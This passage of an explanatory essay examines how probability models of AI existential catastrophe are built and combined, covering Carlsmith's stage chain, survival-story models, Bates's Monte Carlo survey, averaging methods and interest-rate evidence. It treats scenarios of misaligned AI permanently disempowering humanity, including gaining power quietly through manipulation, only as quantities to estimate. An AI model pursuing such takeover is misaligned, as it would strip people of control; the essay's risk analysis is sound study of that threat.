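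This puts the burden of explanation on the optimist, as Bensinger wanted, but it does not change the arithmetic in the way Soares wanted. In both Carlsmith's model and this one, catastrophe requires several things to go wrong, and their probabilities are multiplied. Giving each of the four stories a 50% chance produces a 6.25% estimate of catastrophe, and adding a fifth story at 50% would lower it to about 3%. The larger estimates in the table come from lower confidence in each story, and the paper argues for that lower confidence story by story.

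The philosopher Leonard Dung suggested such a fifth story in a commentary, *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*. Many superhuman AI systems, most of them misaligned, might survive alongside humanity because the others would stop any one that tried to take over. Aschenbrenner had offered states and companies as examples of powerful agents that keep each other in check. Dung argues more broadly that any list of ways to survive may be incomplete. A survival model therefore gives an upper bound on the risk, a disaster model such as Carlsmith's gives a lower bound, and a careful estimator should use both. If someone's lower bound is above their upper bound, at least one set of figures must be wrong.

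Cappelen and colleagues accepted the fifth story and agreed that their result is in principle an upper bound, but they doubted that it is far too high. They say that if you list the obvious reasons a friend might miss your party, it would be odd for him to miss it for a reason not on the list. But the mechanics in the fault-tree experiment knew about ignition systems, and still gave the "other" branch half as much weight as they should have when the tree didn't mention those systems. The experiment shows that a list can seem complete to an expert when it isn't, though it doesn't show that Cappelen and colleagues left out an important way to survive.

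The bounds also hold only if the figures behind them are sound. Omitting a route to catastrophe can make Carlsmith's total too low, but the true risk could still be below his "lower bound" if he has overestimated the chance of disempowerment.

### Links between defences

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, a reply to the journal version of the survival-stories paper, asks what someone should say if they have no idea whether any of the four defences will work. The principle of indifference suggests 50% for each, and so a risk of 6.25%. Grossi thinks this is too low because the defences depend on one another. The best way to supervise very powerful AI is probably to use other AI, and that only works if the other AI is aligned. He therefore divides oversight into two equally likely kinds, one that relies on aligned AI and one that doesn't. Once alignment has failed, only the second kind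 is left, so the chance that oversight works falls from 50% to 25%:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%

Grossi then adds a third kind of oversight, which relies on banning powerful AI. If the ban has failed as well, only one of the three kinds remains. The chance that oversight works is then about 17%, and the risk rises to 10.4%. Grossi describes the first step, from 6.25% to 9.4%, as an increase of roughly 33%, but it is about 50%.

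His assumptions don't quite fit together. He says that oversight by AI is certain to work if AI is aligned and certain to fail if it isn't, so it has the same 50% chance of working as alignment. That accounts for the whole 50% he gave to oversight, which leaves nothing for the second kind, and the risk comes to 12.5%. If he instead keeps the equal split between the two kinds, one or the other always works and the risk is zero. His 9.4% is still possible if aligned AI makes a good supervisor only half the time. Even with that change, a person who has noticed that two defences share a weakness should not give the second a 50% chance of working after the first has failed. Cappelen and colleagues' formula can include this link because it already uses the chance that oversight works given that alignment has failed, but a person entering the estimates has to remember to allow for it.

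Grossi has a more basic objection to what he calls linear models, in which each defence either works or fails and the next one then takes over. He argues that trying to use one defence can weaken another. In his example, an AI accident leads to a serious attempt at a ban, research funding dries up, and somebody builds powerful AI anyway, largely by letting AI improve itself. People then understand the technology less well than if nobody had attempted a ban, so oversight is more likely to fail. The model includes only the ban's failure and doesn't distinguish a world where a ban was tried and failed from one where it was never tried. In principle, the probability for oversight could be an average over both cases, but someone using the model would have to think of the distinction themselves, because the four boxes don't show it.

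Grossi also shows why adding a box for "other survival stories" doesn't solve the problem of a missing route. Giving this box a 50% probability halves the risk from 6.25% to 3.1%. If it contained four separate stories at 50% each, the risk would be 0.4%. Since nobody knows how many unknown stories there are, he concludes that there is no sensible probability, or even range, for the box. This is a stronger argument against using indifference to set the box's probability than against including the box. A person may have reasons to think that unknown defences would add little, for example if they expect a capable adversary to defeat most of them.

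### Lists of routes to disaster

The remaining layout lists several ways for disaster to happen, any one of which is enough. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts scenarios in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans into five categories. Four cover killing intended by a state, another institution, an individual or the AI itself, and the fifth covers unintended extinction. Critch and Tsimerman point out that humanity survives only if it avoids all five.

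Avoiding catastrophe means, by definition, avoiding all five categories of scenario, but this can sound more alarming than it is. If each category has a 5% chance, given that the earlier ones haven't happened, the total is 23%. If each gets a supposedly neutral 50%, the total is 97%. But the number five depends on how the scenarios are divided, and each nuclear-armed state could have been a separate category. One measure, such as a lasting halt to the development of powerful AI, might also block several categories at once, so avoiding all five need not take five separate successes. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns about this as the reverse of the problem Yudkowsky described. Ten routes at 1% each give a total of about 10%, and a small overestimate, to 5% each, raises it to 40%.

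### Whether either direction is neutral

The four layouts differ in whether they describe disaster or survival, and in whether disaster or survival requires several things to happen together. If someone answers 50% to every question, only the second difference affects the total.

| Layout | Example | Risk with three parts at 50% | Risk with six parts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster needs every stage | Carlsmith | 12.5% | 1.6% |
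| Any one defence brings survival | Cappelen and colleagues | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| Survival needs every condition | Soares | 87.5% | 98.4% |
| Any one route brings disaster | Critch and Tsimerman | 87.5% | 98.4% |

None of these is a neutral starting point. A person who answers 50% throughout has let the designer of the model choose the result.

For someone whose probabilities are coherent, the layout makes no difference to the estimate. Soares's three conditions for survival, with 50% for enough time, 75% for easy alignment and 60% for a competent research culture, each given the earlier ones, imply a 22.5% chance of survival. The same beliefs can be written as routes to disaster. Time runs out in 50% of cases. There is time but alignment is hard in 12.5% (50% × 25%). There is time and alignment is easy, but the researchers mishandle it, in 15% (50% × 75% × 40%). These add up to a 77.5% chance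 of disaster, which again leaves 22.5% for survival. The same holds for any model if its parts cover every possibility and each figure takes account of the ones before it.

People's answers are rarely so orderly. Suppose two forecasters both shade their answers towards 50%, saying 75% when they believe 90%. The first thinks disaster requires six stages, each 90% likely, and so believes the risk is 53%. The second thinks survival requires six conditions, each 90% likely, and so believes the risk is 47%. Their beliefs are close, but multiplying their stated answers of 75% gives a risk of 18% for the first and 82% for the second.

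A forecaster can check for this by estimating the risk in both directions and, unlike Carlsmith, not adjusting one set of figures to match the other. If one direction gives a risk of 18% and the other gives 82%, at least one set of figures is wrong, though the gap doesn't show which.

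## What happens when each stage gets a range instead of one number

A forecaster who can't decide whether a stage deserves 10% or 90% can put both values into the model. The usual way to combine such ranges is a *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer works through five steps:

1. For each stage, list the values it might have and how probable each one is.
2. Draw one value for each stage at random.
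3. Multiply the drawn values and record the product.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times.
5. Look at how the recorded products are spread out.

If six independent stages are each equally likely to have a probability of 90% or 10%, there are 64 equally likely combinations, few enough to list by hand. One is 90%, 10%, 90%, 90%, 10% and 90%, which has a product of 0.66%.

| Stages at 90% | Share of draws | Product |
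|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.6% | 53% |
| 5 | 9.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 23.4% | 0.66% |
| 3 | 31.3% | 0.07% |
| 2 | 23.4% | 0.008% |
| 1 | 9.4% | 0.0009% |
| 0 | 1.6% | 0.0001% |

The median is 0.07% and the mean is 1.6%, about 21 times higher. Roughly 89% of draws are below 1%, and more than half of the mean comes from the one combination in which every stage is at 90%.

To run the simulation, the modeller has to choose both the ends of each range and how probable the values between them are. If every value from 10% to 90% were equally likely at each stage, the mean would still be 1.6%, but the median would rise about tenfold, to 0.7%. Few people have evidence about AI that would favour one of these distributions over the other. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues that analysts in this position can express uncertainty without asking for probabilities. For instance, they could report only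 the lowest and highest products, here one in a million and 53%, which assumes very little but doesn't help much with a decision.

### Why the mean depends on the links between stages

Let X and Y be the uncertain probabilities of two stages. To get the mean of their product, multiply each possible pair of values, weight the result by the probability of that pair, and add everything up. If X and Y are independent, the probability of a pair is the probability of x times the probability of y, so the sum splits into two:

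mean of XY = Σ x·y·P(x)·P(y) = (Σ x·P(x)) × (Σ y·P(y)) = mean of X × mean of Y

With two stages from the example, the four possible products are 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%. Their mean is 25%, which is 50% times 50%. Each of the other four stages halves the mean, bringing it to 1.6%. Multiplying six single estimates of 50% gives the same mean without a simulation. Putting ranges on independent stages shows how spread out the results are, but it can't raise or lower their mean.

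Links between the stages can. The *covariance* of X and Y is the mean of (X − mean of X) × (Y − mean of Y). Multiplying out the brackets and rearranging gives:

mean of XY = mean of X × mean of Y + covariance

The covariance is positive when the two values tend to be high together and low together. If the two stages always match, their product is either 81% or 1%, with a mean of 41%, so the covariance adds 16 points. If one is always high when the other is low, the product is always 9%, so the covariance subtracts 16 points. When all six stages rise and fall together, the product is either 53% or one in a million, with a mean of 27%, compared with 1.6% for independent stages.

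Conditional probabilities account for this if the forecaster gives one number per stage and updates each number on the earlier stages having happened. Suppose all six stages are at 90% or all are at 10%, and the two cases are equally likely. The first stage then has a 50% chance. If it happens, that is evidence for the high values, so the chance of the second stage rises to 82%. The third gets 89%, and the remaining three get about 90% each. Multiplying these figures gives the same 27%. A forecaster who wrote 50% at every stage would be making the error that Yudkowsky warned about, and a simulation that drew the six stages' probabilities independently would contain the same error.

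### Bates's simulation

In 2022 Bates, a health economist, applied Monte Carlo simulation to AI risk in an entry for an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable funder. The fund's own central estimate of the risk once AGI exists was 15%. Bates took the method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), which addresses the conflict between estimates that imply many alien civilisations and the lack of any sign of them.

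The toy example in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* multiplies nine factors to get the chance that a civilisation arises around a given star. Each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the middle value, 0.1, for all nine gives one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations and would almost never be empty. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few very low factors are enough to leave it with no civilisations.

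Bates took his inputs from a survey of 42 readers of three online forums where people discuss AI risk. Fourteen of the respondents described themselves as at least marginally expert. His six stages follow Carlsmith's, except that he assumed AGI exists, dropped the 2070 deadline, and added a stage to exclude cases in which people deliberately give AI a catastrophic task.

| Stage, assuming the earlier ones | All 42 | Experts |
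|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AI is much harder to build at first | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets inputs that let it do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |
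| Answer when asked for the total directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

As with the superforecasters and Carlsmith, disempowerment accounts for the largest part of the gap between the two columns, about 62% on a logarithmic scale.

Bates simulated 5,000 forecasts. For each one, he picked one respondent's answer at random for every stage, so a single forecast could combine the views of six people. His headline estimate of the risk was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the forecasts' odds converted back to a probability. Just over half of the forecasts were below 3%, so he concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. About 5% of the forecasts were 50% or higher.

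He said the estimate fell from 18.7% to 1.6% because high and low draws don't cancel out. Four draws of 60% followed by one of 10% give a product of about 1%, and even a final draw of 100% can't raise it. He thought other modellers had missed this and were overestimating the risk. His explanation is correct for a typical draw, but high draws do cancel out low ones in the mean. In the 90%-or-10% example, the rare draws in which nearly every stage is high exactly offset all the others.

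The mean of Bates's simulated forecasts was 9.7%. When a reader asked him to multiply the ordinary means of the six stages, he got 9.74%, as the derivation for independent stages predicts. The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore comes from his choice of averages. Both figures use geometric means of odds, which are pulled towards 0% or 100% by answers close to either end. Most answers about single stages were high, so this average was above the ordinary mean at most stages, and the product was 18.7%. Most of the simulated totals were low, so the same kind of average was below their ordinary mean, at 1.6%.

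### His checks

Bates tested whether the lopsided results came from his particular data. With only the experts' answers, 35–40% of the forecasts were below 3%, down from about half. The share was similar when he used figures from Carlsmith and Carlsmith's reviewers. To match the Future Fund's question, he assumed that AGI arrives and multiplied their odds by 1.5, an adjustment he called ad hoc. When he varied Carlsmith's own figures by at most 1%, the results stayed close to Carlsmith's total, as they should if the wide spread of answers causes the lopsidedness. Merging the stages into four made very low totals less common but hardly changed the geometric mean.

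Another check, which a reader suggested, changed the headline more. Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers at each stage, and the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%. The headline therefore depends heavily on a handful of very low answers from a sample of 42 volunteers. (He took up the structure of the model in a second essay.)

### Three averages of the same five estimates

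Suppose five people put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. Their mean is 17% and their median is 5%. For the geometric mean of odds, convert each estimate to odds, multiply the five together and take the fifth root:

(0.0010 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.25 × 1.5)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0457, or a probability of 4.4%

| Change to the estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
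| None | 17% | 5% | 4.4% |
| Lowest falls from 0.1% to 0.001% | 17% | 5% | 1.8% |
| Highest rises from 60% to 99% | 25% | 5% | 9.6% |

Which average to use depends on what the five numbers represent. If they describe five possible worlds, and nothing shows which one is real, the probability of catastrophe is their mean. Out of 500 such worlds, 100 of each kind, about 86 would end in catastrophe, which is 17%. The mean is also the right average for the six stages that rise and fall together. If a fair coin decides between a 53% risk and a one-in-a-million risk, the chance of catastrophe is 27%. The geometric mean of odds gives 0.1%. A bookmaker who used that figure to price tickets that pay £1 if catastrophe happens would take in a tenth of a penny per ticket and pay out 27 pence on average.

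The comparison with the Fermi paradox fails because AI catastrophe, as Bates models it, either happens or doesn't, and the probability of a single event is the mean of its possible probabilities. With many stars, the average number of civilisations is a poor guide to the chance of finding none, because galaxies with thousands of civilisations raise the average without making empty galaxies any less likely. In a galaxy with one star, the chance of a civilisation would be one in a billion whether or not anyone simulated the nine factors. Ted Sanders, who had also entered the later contest in which Bates won a prize, made a similar objection in the comments on the contest's results. He thought that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's reasoning made perfect sense for aliens and almost none for probabilities of probabilities. After rereading Bates's essay, he accepted that Bates was averaging people's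 forecasts, and decided that treating the stages as independent was the larger error.

When the five numbers are opinions, there is a real case for the geometric mean of odds. Jaime Sevilla, a researcher who has compared ways of averaging forecasts, wrote in the same discussion that it has the best record on complex events under two standard scoring rules, though nobody can test it on existential catastrophe. It also fits well with Bayesian updating. If all five people learn of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, their geometric mean goes from 4.4% to 31%, whether they update before averaging or afterwards. With the ordinary mean, the order matters: averaging first gives 68%, and updating first gives 42%. (If exactly one of the five is right, the evidence should also shift weight towards the people who gave higher figures, since they made it more probable, and then both orders give 68%.)

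*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the ordinary mean even for opinions. It imagines two experts, one saying 1% and the other 10%, and someone who doesn't know which to trust. The mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. Someone who thinks one expert is right and the other wrong is again averaging over possible worlds, and should say 5.5%. If each expert has part of the evidence, both may be wrong, and the track record Sevilla cites matters more. Disagreement about AI is probably a mix of the two. People have different information, but many also disagree about basic questions on which one side must be wrong, such as whether training tends to produce systems that seek power.

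Extreme answers can also distort either average. Because a single 0% would make the geometric mean zero, Bates had changed every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99%. He left other answers alone, so 0.1% counted as lower than 0%. Sevilla thought people who answer 0% aren't taking the question seriously and can safely be ignored, and he suggested pulling other extreme answers in to the 5th and 95th percentiles. He added that the ordinary mean gives too much influence to people who give very high answers.

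### The objection about mixing people's answers

*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft 2023) lists Bates among the third-prize winners, who each received $25,000. The judges had 135 submissions, and warned that they didn't endorse every argument in the winning entries and had sometimes rewarded a clear case for a conclusion they rejected. Zach Stein-Perlman commented under the announcement that the headline figure should have been the mean, 9.7%. Sevilla thought the core problem was that Bates had treated people's answers at different stages as independent, and had little objection to the choice of average.

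Suppose the 90% and 10% in the six-stage example come from two people, a worried one who says 90% at every stage and a relaxed one who says 10%. Their totals are 53% and one in a million, with a mean of 27%. If a computer instead picks one of their answers at random for each stage, there are 64 possible combinations, 62 of which match neither person's views, and the mean falls to 1.6%. A reader of the essay used a similar pair to argue that some real respondents are probably more optimistic than others at every stage.

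Bates called this unquestionably the strongest argument against his method. He found somewhat more correlation between stages in the survey than chance would produce, mostly involving alignment difficulty, but judged that it wouldn't change his conclusions much. At another reader's suggestion, he also compared the mixed forecasts with the products of each person's own six answers.

| Average | Answers mixed across people | Each person's own answers |
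|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |

Some of the difference between the columns comes from respondents who skipped questions. Bates concluded that correlation might be lowering his result by about 50%, which he didn't consider fatal given that the answers differ by factors of ten or more. But the geometric mean is a poor way to detect correlation. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, whether or not the factors are linked. Linking the stages therefore doesn't change the geometric mean of the probabilities, and for small probabilities the geometric mean of odds is nearly the same. In the six-stage example, making the stages rise and fall together moves it only from 0.07% to 0.11%, while the mean goes from 1.6% to 27%. The near-doubling of the mean in Bates's data is a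 better guide to how much the mixing matters.

Sevilla's remedy was to average people's totals using the geometric mean of odds. The survey contains two versions of each person's total. The totals from multiplying each person's own stages average 2.3%, while the totals people gave when Bates asked directly average 23.2%, using the same formula for almost the same group. Bates had described the responses as consistent because 23.2% is close to 18.7%, but the 18.7% comes from averaging each stage before multiplying. Some of Carlsmith's superforecasters also gave totals far above the product of their own stages. Whichever is nearer the truth, choosing between the direct answers and the products changes this survey's result by a factor of ten, more than any of the disputed averages changes the result for the mixed forecasts.

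### What a spread of answers describes

In his replies, Bates said he had only a weak preference for the geometric mean and cared more about the whole distribution. He compared the situation to buying a house in a neighbourhood where about 10% of houses catch fire each year. A builder then tells you that houses wired by one bad electrician have a 50% chance of fire each year, and all the others 1%. The average risk hasn't changed, but now you should find out who did the wiring, and either sell the house or stop worrying. For the same reason, he wanted funders to spend more on finding out whether the risk from AI is high or low, starting with whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over.

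This advice is good if the spread reflects facts that somebody could discover, but Bates's survey can't show that it does. He asked for one number per stage, and some respondents told him that a single number didn't capture what they thought. One person may answer 50% because they believe the outcome is as random as a coin toss, in which case no research would help. Another may answer 50% because they think alignment is either very easy or nearly impossible and don't know which, in which case research could help a great deal. Bates's distribution shows how much 42 people's answers differ after a computer has shuffled them, so "more likely than not below 3%" means that slightly more than half of the shuffled forecasts are below 3%. Treating that share as the chance that we live in a low-risk world assumes that each forecast is equally likely to be right.

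## How time, outside evidence and model error change the result

The result of Carlsmith's model depends only on whether all six premises turn out true, not on what else happens first. Most models of AI risk are static in this way, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper that grew out of a workshop with 22 experts and deals mainly with misuse and some loss-of-control risks. In reality, defenders adapt and safeguards improve. Modellers can include these changes, but each one adds more uncertain inputs.

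### A race between alignment and catastrophe

Bates tried adding time in a second essay, *The Race to the End of Humanity*. He argued that a chain of stages gives the chance that AI ever causes a catastrophe, when what matters is whether that happens first. He therefore simulated a race between three outcomes: a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, which has to pass stages like Carlsmith's; a solution to alignment so complete that the risk drops to zero; and any other disaster that would end the race, such as a pandemic, a permanent totalitarian government or people deliberately using AI to cause a catastrophe.

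He took the inputs from his earlier survey of forum readers and assumed that somebody invents advanced AI before 2070. He fixed the probability of each stage at the survey average and let only the dates vary, so that any change in the result would come from the new structure. Adding the race lowered the risk from out-of-control AI by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%.

The survey's median date for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and its median date for solving alignment was 2060. In a model that used only those medians, alignment would always be solved a few years too late. As an invented example with dates that vary, suppose a catastrophe is due in 2040, 2055 or 2080, and alignment is solved in 2050, 2060 or never, with each option equally likely. The middle dates still put catastrophe first, but alignment comes first in three of the nine possible pairs. It would therefore prevent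 a third of the catastrophes and reduce a 9.8% risk to about 6.5%.

That result depends on the two dates being independent. If fast AI progress brings both forward and slow progress delays both, catastrophe dates of 2040, 2055 and 2080 might pair with alignment dates of 2050, 2060 and never. Catastrophe then always comes first, and the risk stays at 9.8%. Bates seems to have drawn each date separately from the survey answers, so one run could combine one person's early date for alignment with another's late date for catastrophe. About 20% of respondents put alignment before catastrophe, so keeping each person's dates together would cut the risk by roughly a fifth, to 7.8%, before counting the other disasters.

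Moving the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk, because researchers had longer to solve alignment. Bates calculated that each year of delay adds about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a good future with AI, though he doubted that his model could support such a precise figure. Adding the race makes much less difference if catastrophe would come soon, so a reader who expects dangerous AI within a few years has reason to stay closer to 9.8%.

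Bates acknowledged several weaknesses. Alignment may come in many partial steps instead of one, and progress may depend on money or expertise more than on time. Governments may speed up or slow down research once they see the danger. He treated respondents who gave no date for alignment as believing that nobody will ever solve it, which raises the modelled risk if some of them simply skipped the question. Part of the reduction also doesn't make the world safer, because a world destroyed by a pandemic before AI can destroy it counts as one without an AI catastrophe.

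Another problem is double counting. Some respondents had probably already allowed for researchers solving alignment in time when they estimated the chance that AI would permanently disempower humanity. If so, the race subtracts that outcome a second time, and Bates corrected the 9.8% by too much.

### Blending a model with outside views

A chain of stages can leave out more than time. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (Martin, Chrisman and Englander, 2023) puts Carlsmith's premises into an interactive model and adds a way to include arguments from outside it. Users set a slider for each of the six premises and can compare their result with those of Carlsmith and his reviewers. In a sample run with very optimistic settings, the chance of existential catastrophe was 0.37%.

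Martin and colleagues give the reviewers' median as 9.15%, about three times the median of the twelve published totals. They may have multiplied together the reviewers' median for each stage instead of taking the median of the reviewers' totals.

The model can also use a range for each input instead of a single figure, based on how much the reviewers disagreed. In one run, 10% of the resulting distribution was above 17% and 5% was above 27%. In another, half was below 1%. Most of the draws mix different experts' answers, as in Bates's first simulation, although Martin and colleagues describe these shares of the distribution as shares of experts. When they widened the ranges around Carlsmith's own figures, the median fell from 5% to about 0.75% and the mean hardly changed. They point out that the median would rise instead in a model where survival needs six things to go right, and conclude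 that the gain in safety is an illusion.

The outside views come from five reference classes:

- *New species*: more capable species have often displaced less capable ones.
- *Earlier predictions of doom*: well-argued forecasts of catastrophe have often been wrong, partly because forecasters underestimate how people respond to warnings.
- *The most important century*: any given century is unlikely to be the decisive one, though today's unusually fast growth weakens that objection.
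- *Futurism in general*: long-range forecasts that nobody can check along the way have a poor record.
- *Transformative technology*: people often overestimate how much a new technology will change.

The user judges how strongly such considerations, taken alone, point to catastrophe, and then decides how much weight to give them relative to Carlsmith's model. At its simplest, this is a weighted average. If *w* is the weight on the model and the outside view has a weight of 1:

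blended risk = (*w* × model's result + outside view) ÷ (*w* + 1)

The table applies this to Carlsmith's 5%, using invented outside views.

| Outside view | Model counts three times as much | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 8.8% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 16.3% | 27.5% |

Averaging the model's result with an outside estimate at equal weights can lower it by at most half, even if the outside estimate is zero, but a high outside estimate can raise it several times over. Combining 5% and 0.1% this way gives 2.6%, while the geometric mean of odds would give 0.7%.

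One of the modellers later discussed the model with fellows of PIBBSS, an AI safety research programme. They thought its default settings gave too little weight to outside views, and suggested equal weights. They said that investors did not seem to expect transformative AI soon, and that few people had scrutinised the arguments for the risk, especially those about how hard alignment is. They also mentioned that we see no sign of alien civilisations. This fits better with civilisations destroying themselves than with AI takeovers, presumably because an AI that took over a planet might spread far enough for us to notice.

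The fellows also doubted Carlsmith's stages, because an AI that gained power quietly, through manipulation and economic pressure, might never cause the $1 trillion of damage that his fourth premise requires. The later stages are also difficult to estimate because, even if alignment is hard, some developers might build aligned systems and use them for defence. The fellows thought the structure tended to give optimistic estimates overall, but they didn't want to replace it with one in which humanity survives only if many steps succeed.

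Giving each estimate equal weight can count the same reasoning twice. Carlsmith's model and the comparison with new species both rest on the idea that more capable agents may take control from less capable ones, so they are not independent evidence. Interest rates, by contrast, reflect the decisions of people with money at stake, most of whom were not thinking about Carlsmith's premises.

### What interest rates can add

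*AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, as evidence about when transformative AI will arrive. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the view that prices reflect what investors collectively know. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them, and less saving should raise real rates. Real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, so the paper concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong.

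In a simple model from *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), an extra 1% annual chance of extinction raises the interest rate by about one percentage point. A 10% risk over the next decade, close to Hubinger's lower limit, is about 1% a year, so investors who believed it should demand a noticeably higher rate. Carlsmith's original 5%, spread over about 50 years, is only 0.1% a year. Its effect would be hard to distinguish from everything else that moves long-term rates, although the economic growth that such AI might bring would also push them up. Low rates are therefore some evidence that investors don't share Hubinger's view, but little evidence of whether they believe in a 5% risk by 2070.

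Andrews and Farboodi also looked at how yields on US government bonds moved around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Investors seem to react to AI, but greater fear of extinction or hope of rapid growth would have raised yields.

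In the simple model, the average release lowered either expected growth or the annual chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance). Other models explain the same falls in rates without lower expected growth. AI profits might go to wealthy people who save more of them, or make government debt look safer. Greater uncertainty about the future can also lower rates by leading people to save more. So can fear of a disaster that most people would survive, because safe bonds would still pay out. An AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity could be such a disaster, so low rates don't show that investors think one is unlikely. Andrews and Farboodi say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

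### When the model itself may be wrong

The weights in a blend have a natural interpretation as the chance that the model is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the observation that a calculated risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the total risk is:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

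Suppose a model gives a 1% risk, has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the risk if it is wrong is 10%. The total is then:

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 0.8% + 2% = 2.8%

About 70% of the total comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. Giving a model three times the weight of an outside view is equivalent to assuming a 25% chance that the model is wrong and using the outside view's risk estimate if it is. The PIBBSS fellows' equal weights imply a 50% chance that the model is wrong.

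The correction matters most when the model's own risk estimate is tiny. The table uses the same 20% chance of error and 10% risk if the model is wrong.

| Model's result | Total risk | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 2.0% | Up 2,000 times |
| 1% | 2.8% | Up 2.8 times |
| 5% | 6.0% | Up 1.2 times |
| 10% | 10% | None |
| 50% | 42% | Down 1.2 times |
| 90% | 74% | Down 1.2 times |

Ord and colleagues were considering risks such as particle accelerator disasters, for which physicists had calculated extremely low probabilities. In their example, a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the total chance of disaster is just over one in a million.

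Ord and colleagues divide possible errors into three kinds. The background theory may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it. The model may leave something out, as when the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test ignored a reaction in lithium-7 and got an explosion of 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. Or the calculation may contain a mistake. Ord and colleagues note that small chances of error add up, so an accelerator safety argument with about 30 steps would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance.

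Arguments about AI rest on less settled theory than arguments in particle physics, so they are surely much more likely to contain a serious flaw. They contain simple mistakes too. Bates, for example, at one point described his one-third reduction as an increase.

Ord and colleagues accept the objection that doubt about an argument can, in general, lower a risk estimate as easily as raise it, but they reply that almost any alternative to a figure close to zero is higher. Almost any alternative to a figure close to 100% is lower, so the same doubt would reduce Soares's estimate. Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take the report's one-in-a-billion figure at face value, the combined estimate is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's.

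The formula applies to a model's output, but a person's overall judgement may already allow for error. Thorstad's total for Carlsmith's premises was 0.00002%. If he only multiplied his stages to get that figure, allowing for a 1% chance that his reasoning is flawed, and a 5% risk if it is, would raise the total to about 0.05%, or 2,500 times as high. If he had already allowed for being wrong, the formula would count his doubts twice.

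The risk if the model is wrong is the hardest number to supply. In the first example, lowering it from 10% to 0.1% reduces the total from 2.8% to 0.8%, and raising it to 50% increases the total to 10.8%. The model can't provide this number, so it has to come from a prior or another model. A second argument helps most if it would not fail for the same reasons as the first.

### Catastrophes people recover from, and losses without one

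Some of what a model leaves out can have its own term in the calculation. In October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, traced how failures might start, spread and get past safeguards. They separate a civilisation-scale catastrophe from an existential outcome, meaning extinction, irreversible collapse or a permanent loss of human control. Where C is the catastrophe, E is an existential outcome and Q is the chance of avoiding every such outcome if C happens:

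P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the chance that a catastrophe does not become existential (Q) is 70%, and the chance of an existential outcome without a catastrophe is 2%, the total existential risk is 10% × 30% + 2% = 5%. Carlsmith's chain leaves out most of that 2% because it counts only outcomes that involve a very expensive failure. People could instead hand over control gradually, without any disaster, until they could no longer take it back.

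The equation follows from the rules of probability and doesn't assume that its parts are independent. It also shows that the chance of recovery can fall even when safety improves. Suppose safety measures halve the chance of catastrophe in the example, mainly by preventing catastrophes that people would have recovered from, and Q falls to 50%. The first term still drops from 3% to 2.5%.

Sienicki and Sienicki put no numbers into the equation. They also decline to rank the assumptions by importance because they have no calibrated inputs for measuring it.

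### Structure compared with inputs

Bates and Carlsmith do provide numbers, which allow a rough comparison.

| What changed | Result | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Structure: alignment may come first (Bates) | 9.8% to 6.7% | Down 1.5 times |
| Structure: each person's answers kept together (Bates, mean) | 9.6% to 17.3% | Up 1.8 times |
| Structure: three stages instead of six (Carlsmith) | 5.1% to 4.6% | Down 1.1 times |
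| Structure: 20% chance of model error (invented example) | 1% to 2.8% | Up 2.8 times |
| Inputs: alignment difficulty made certain (Carlsmith) | 5.1% to 12.8% | Up 2.5 times |
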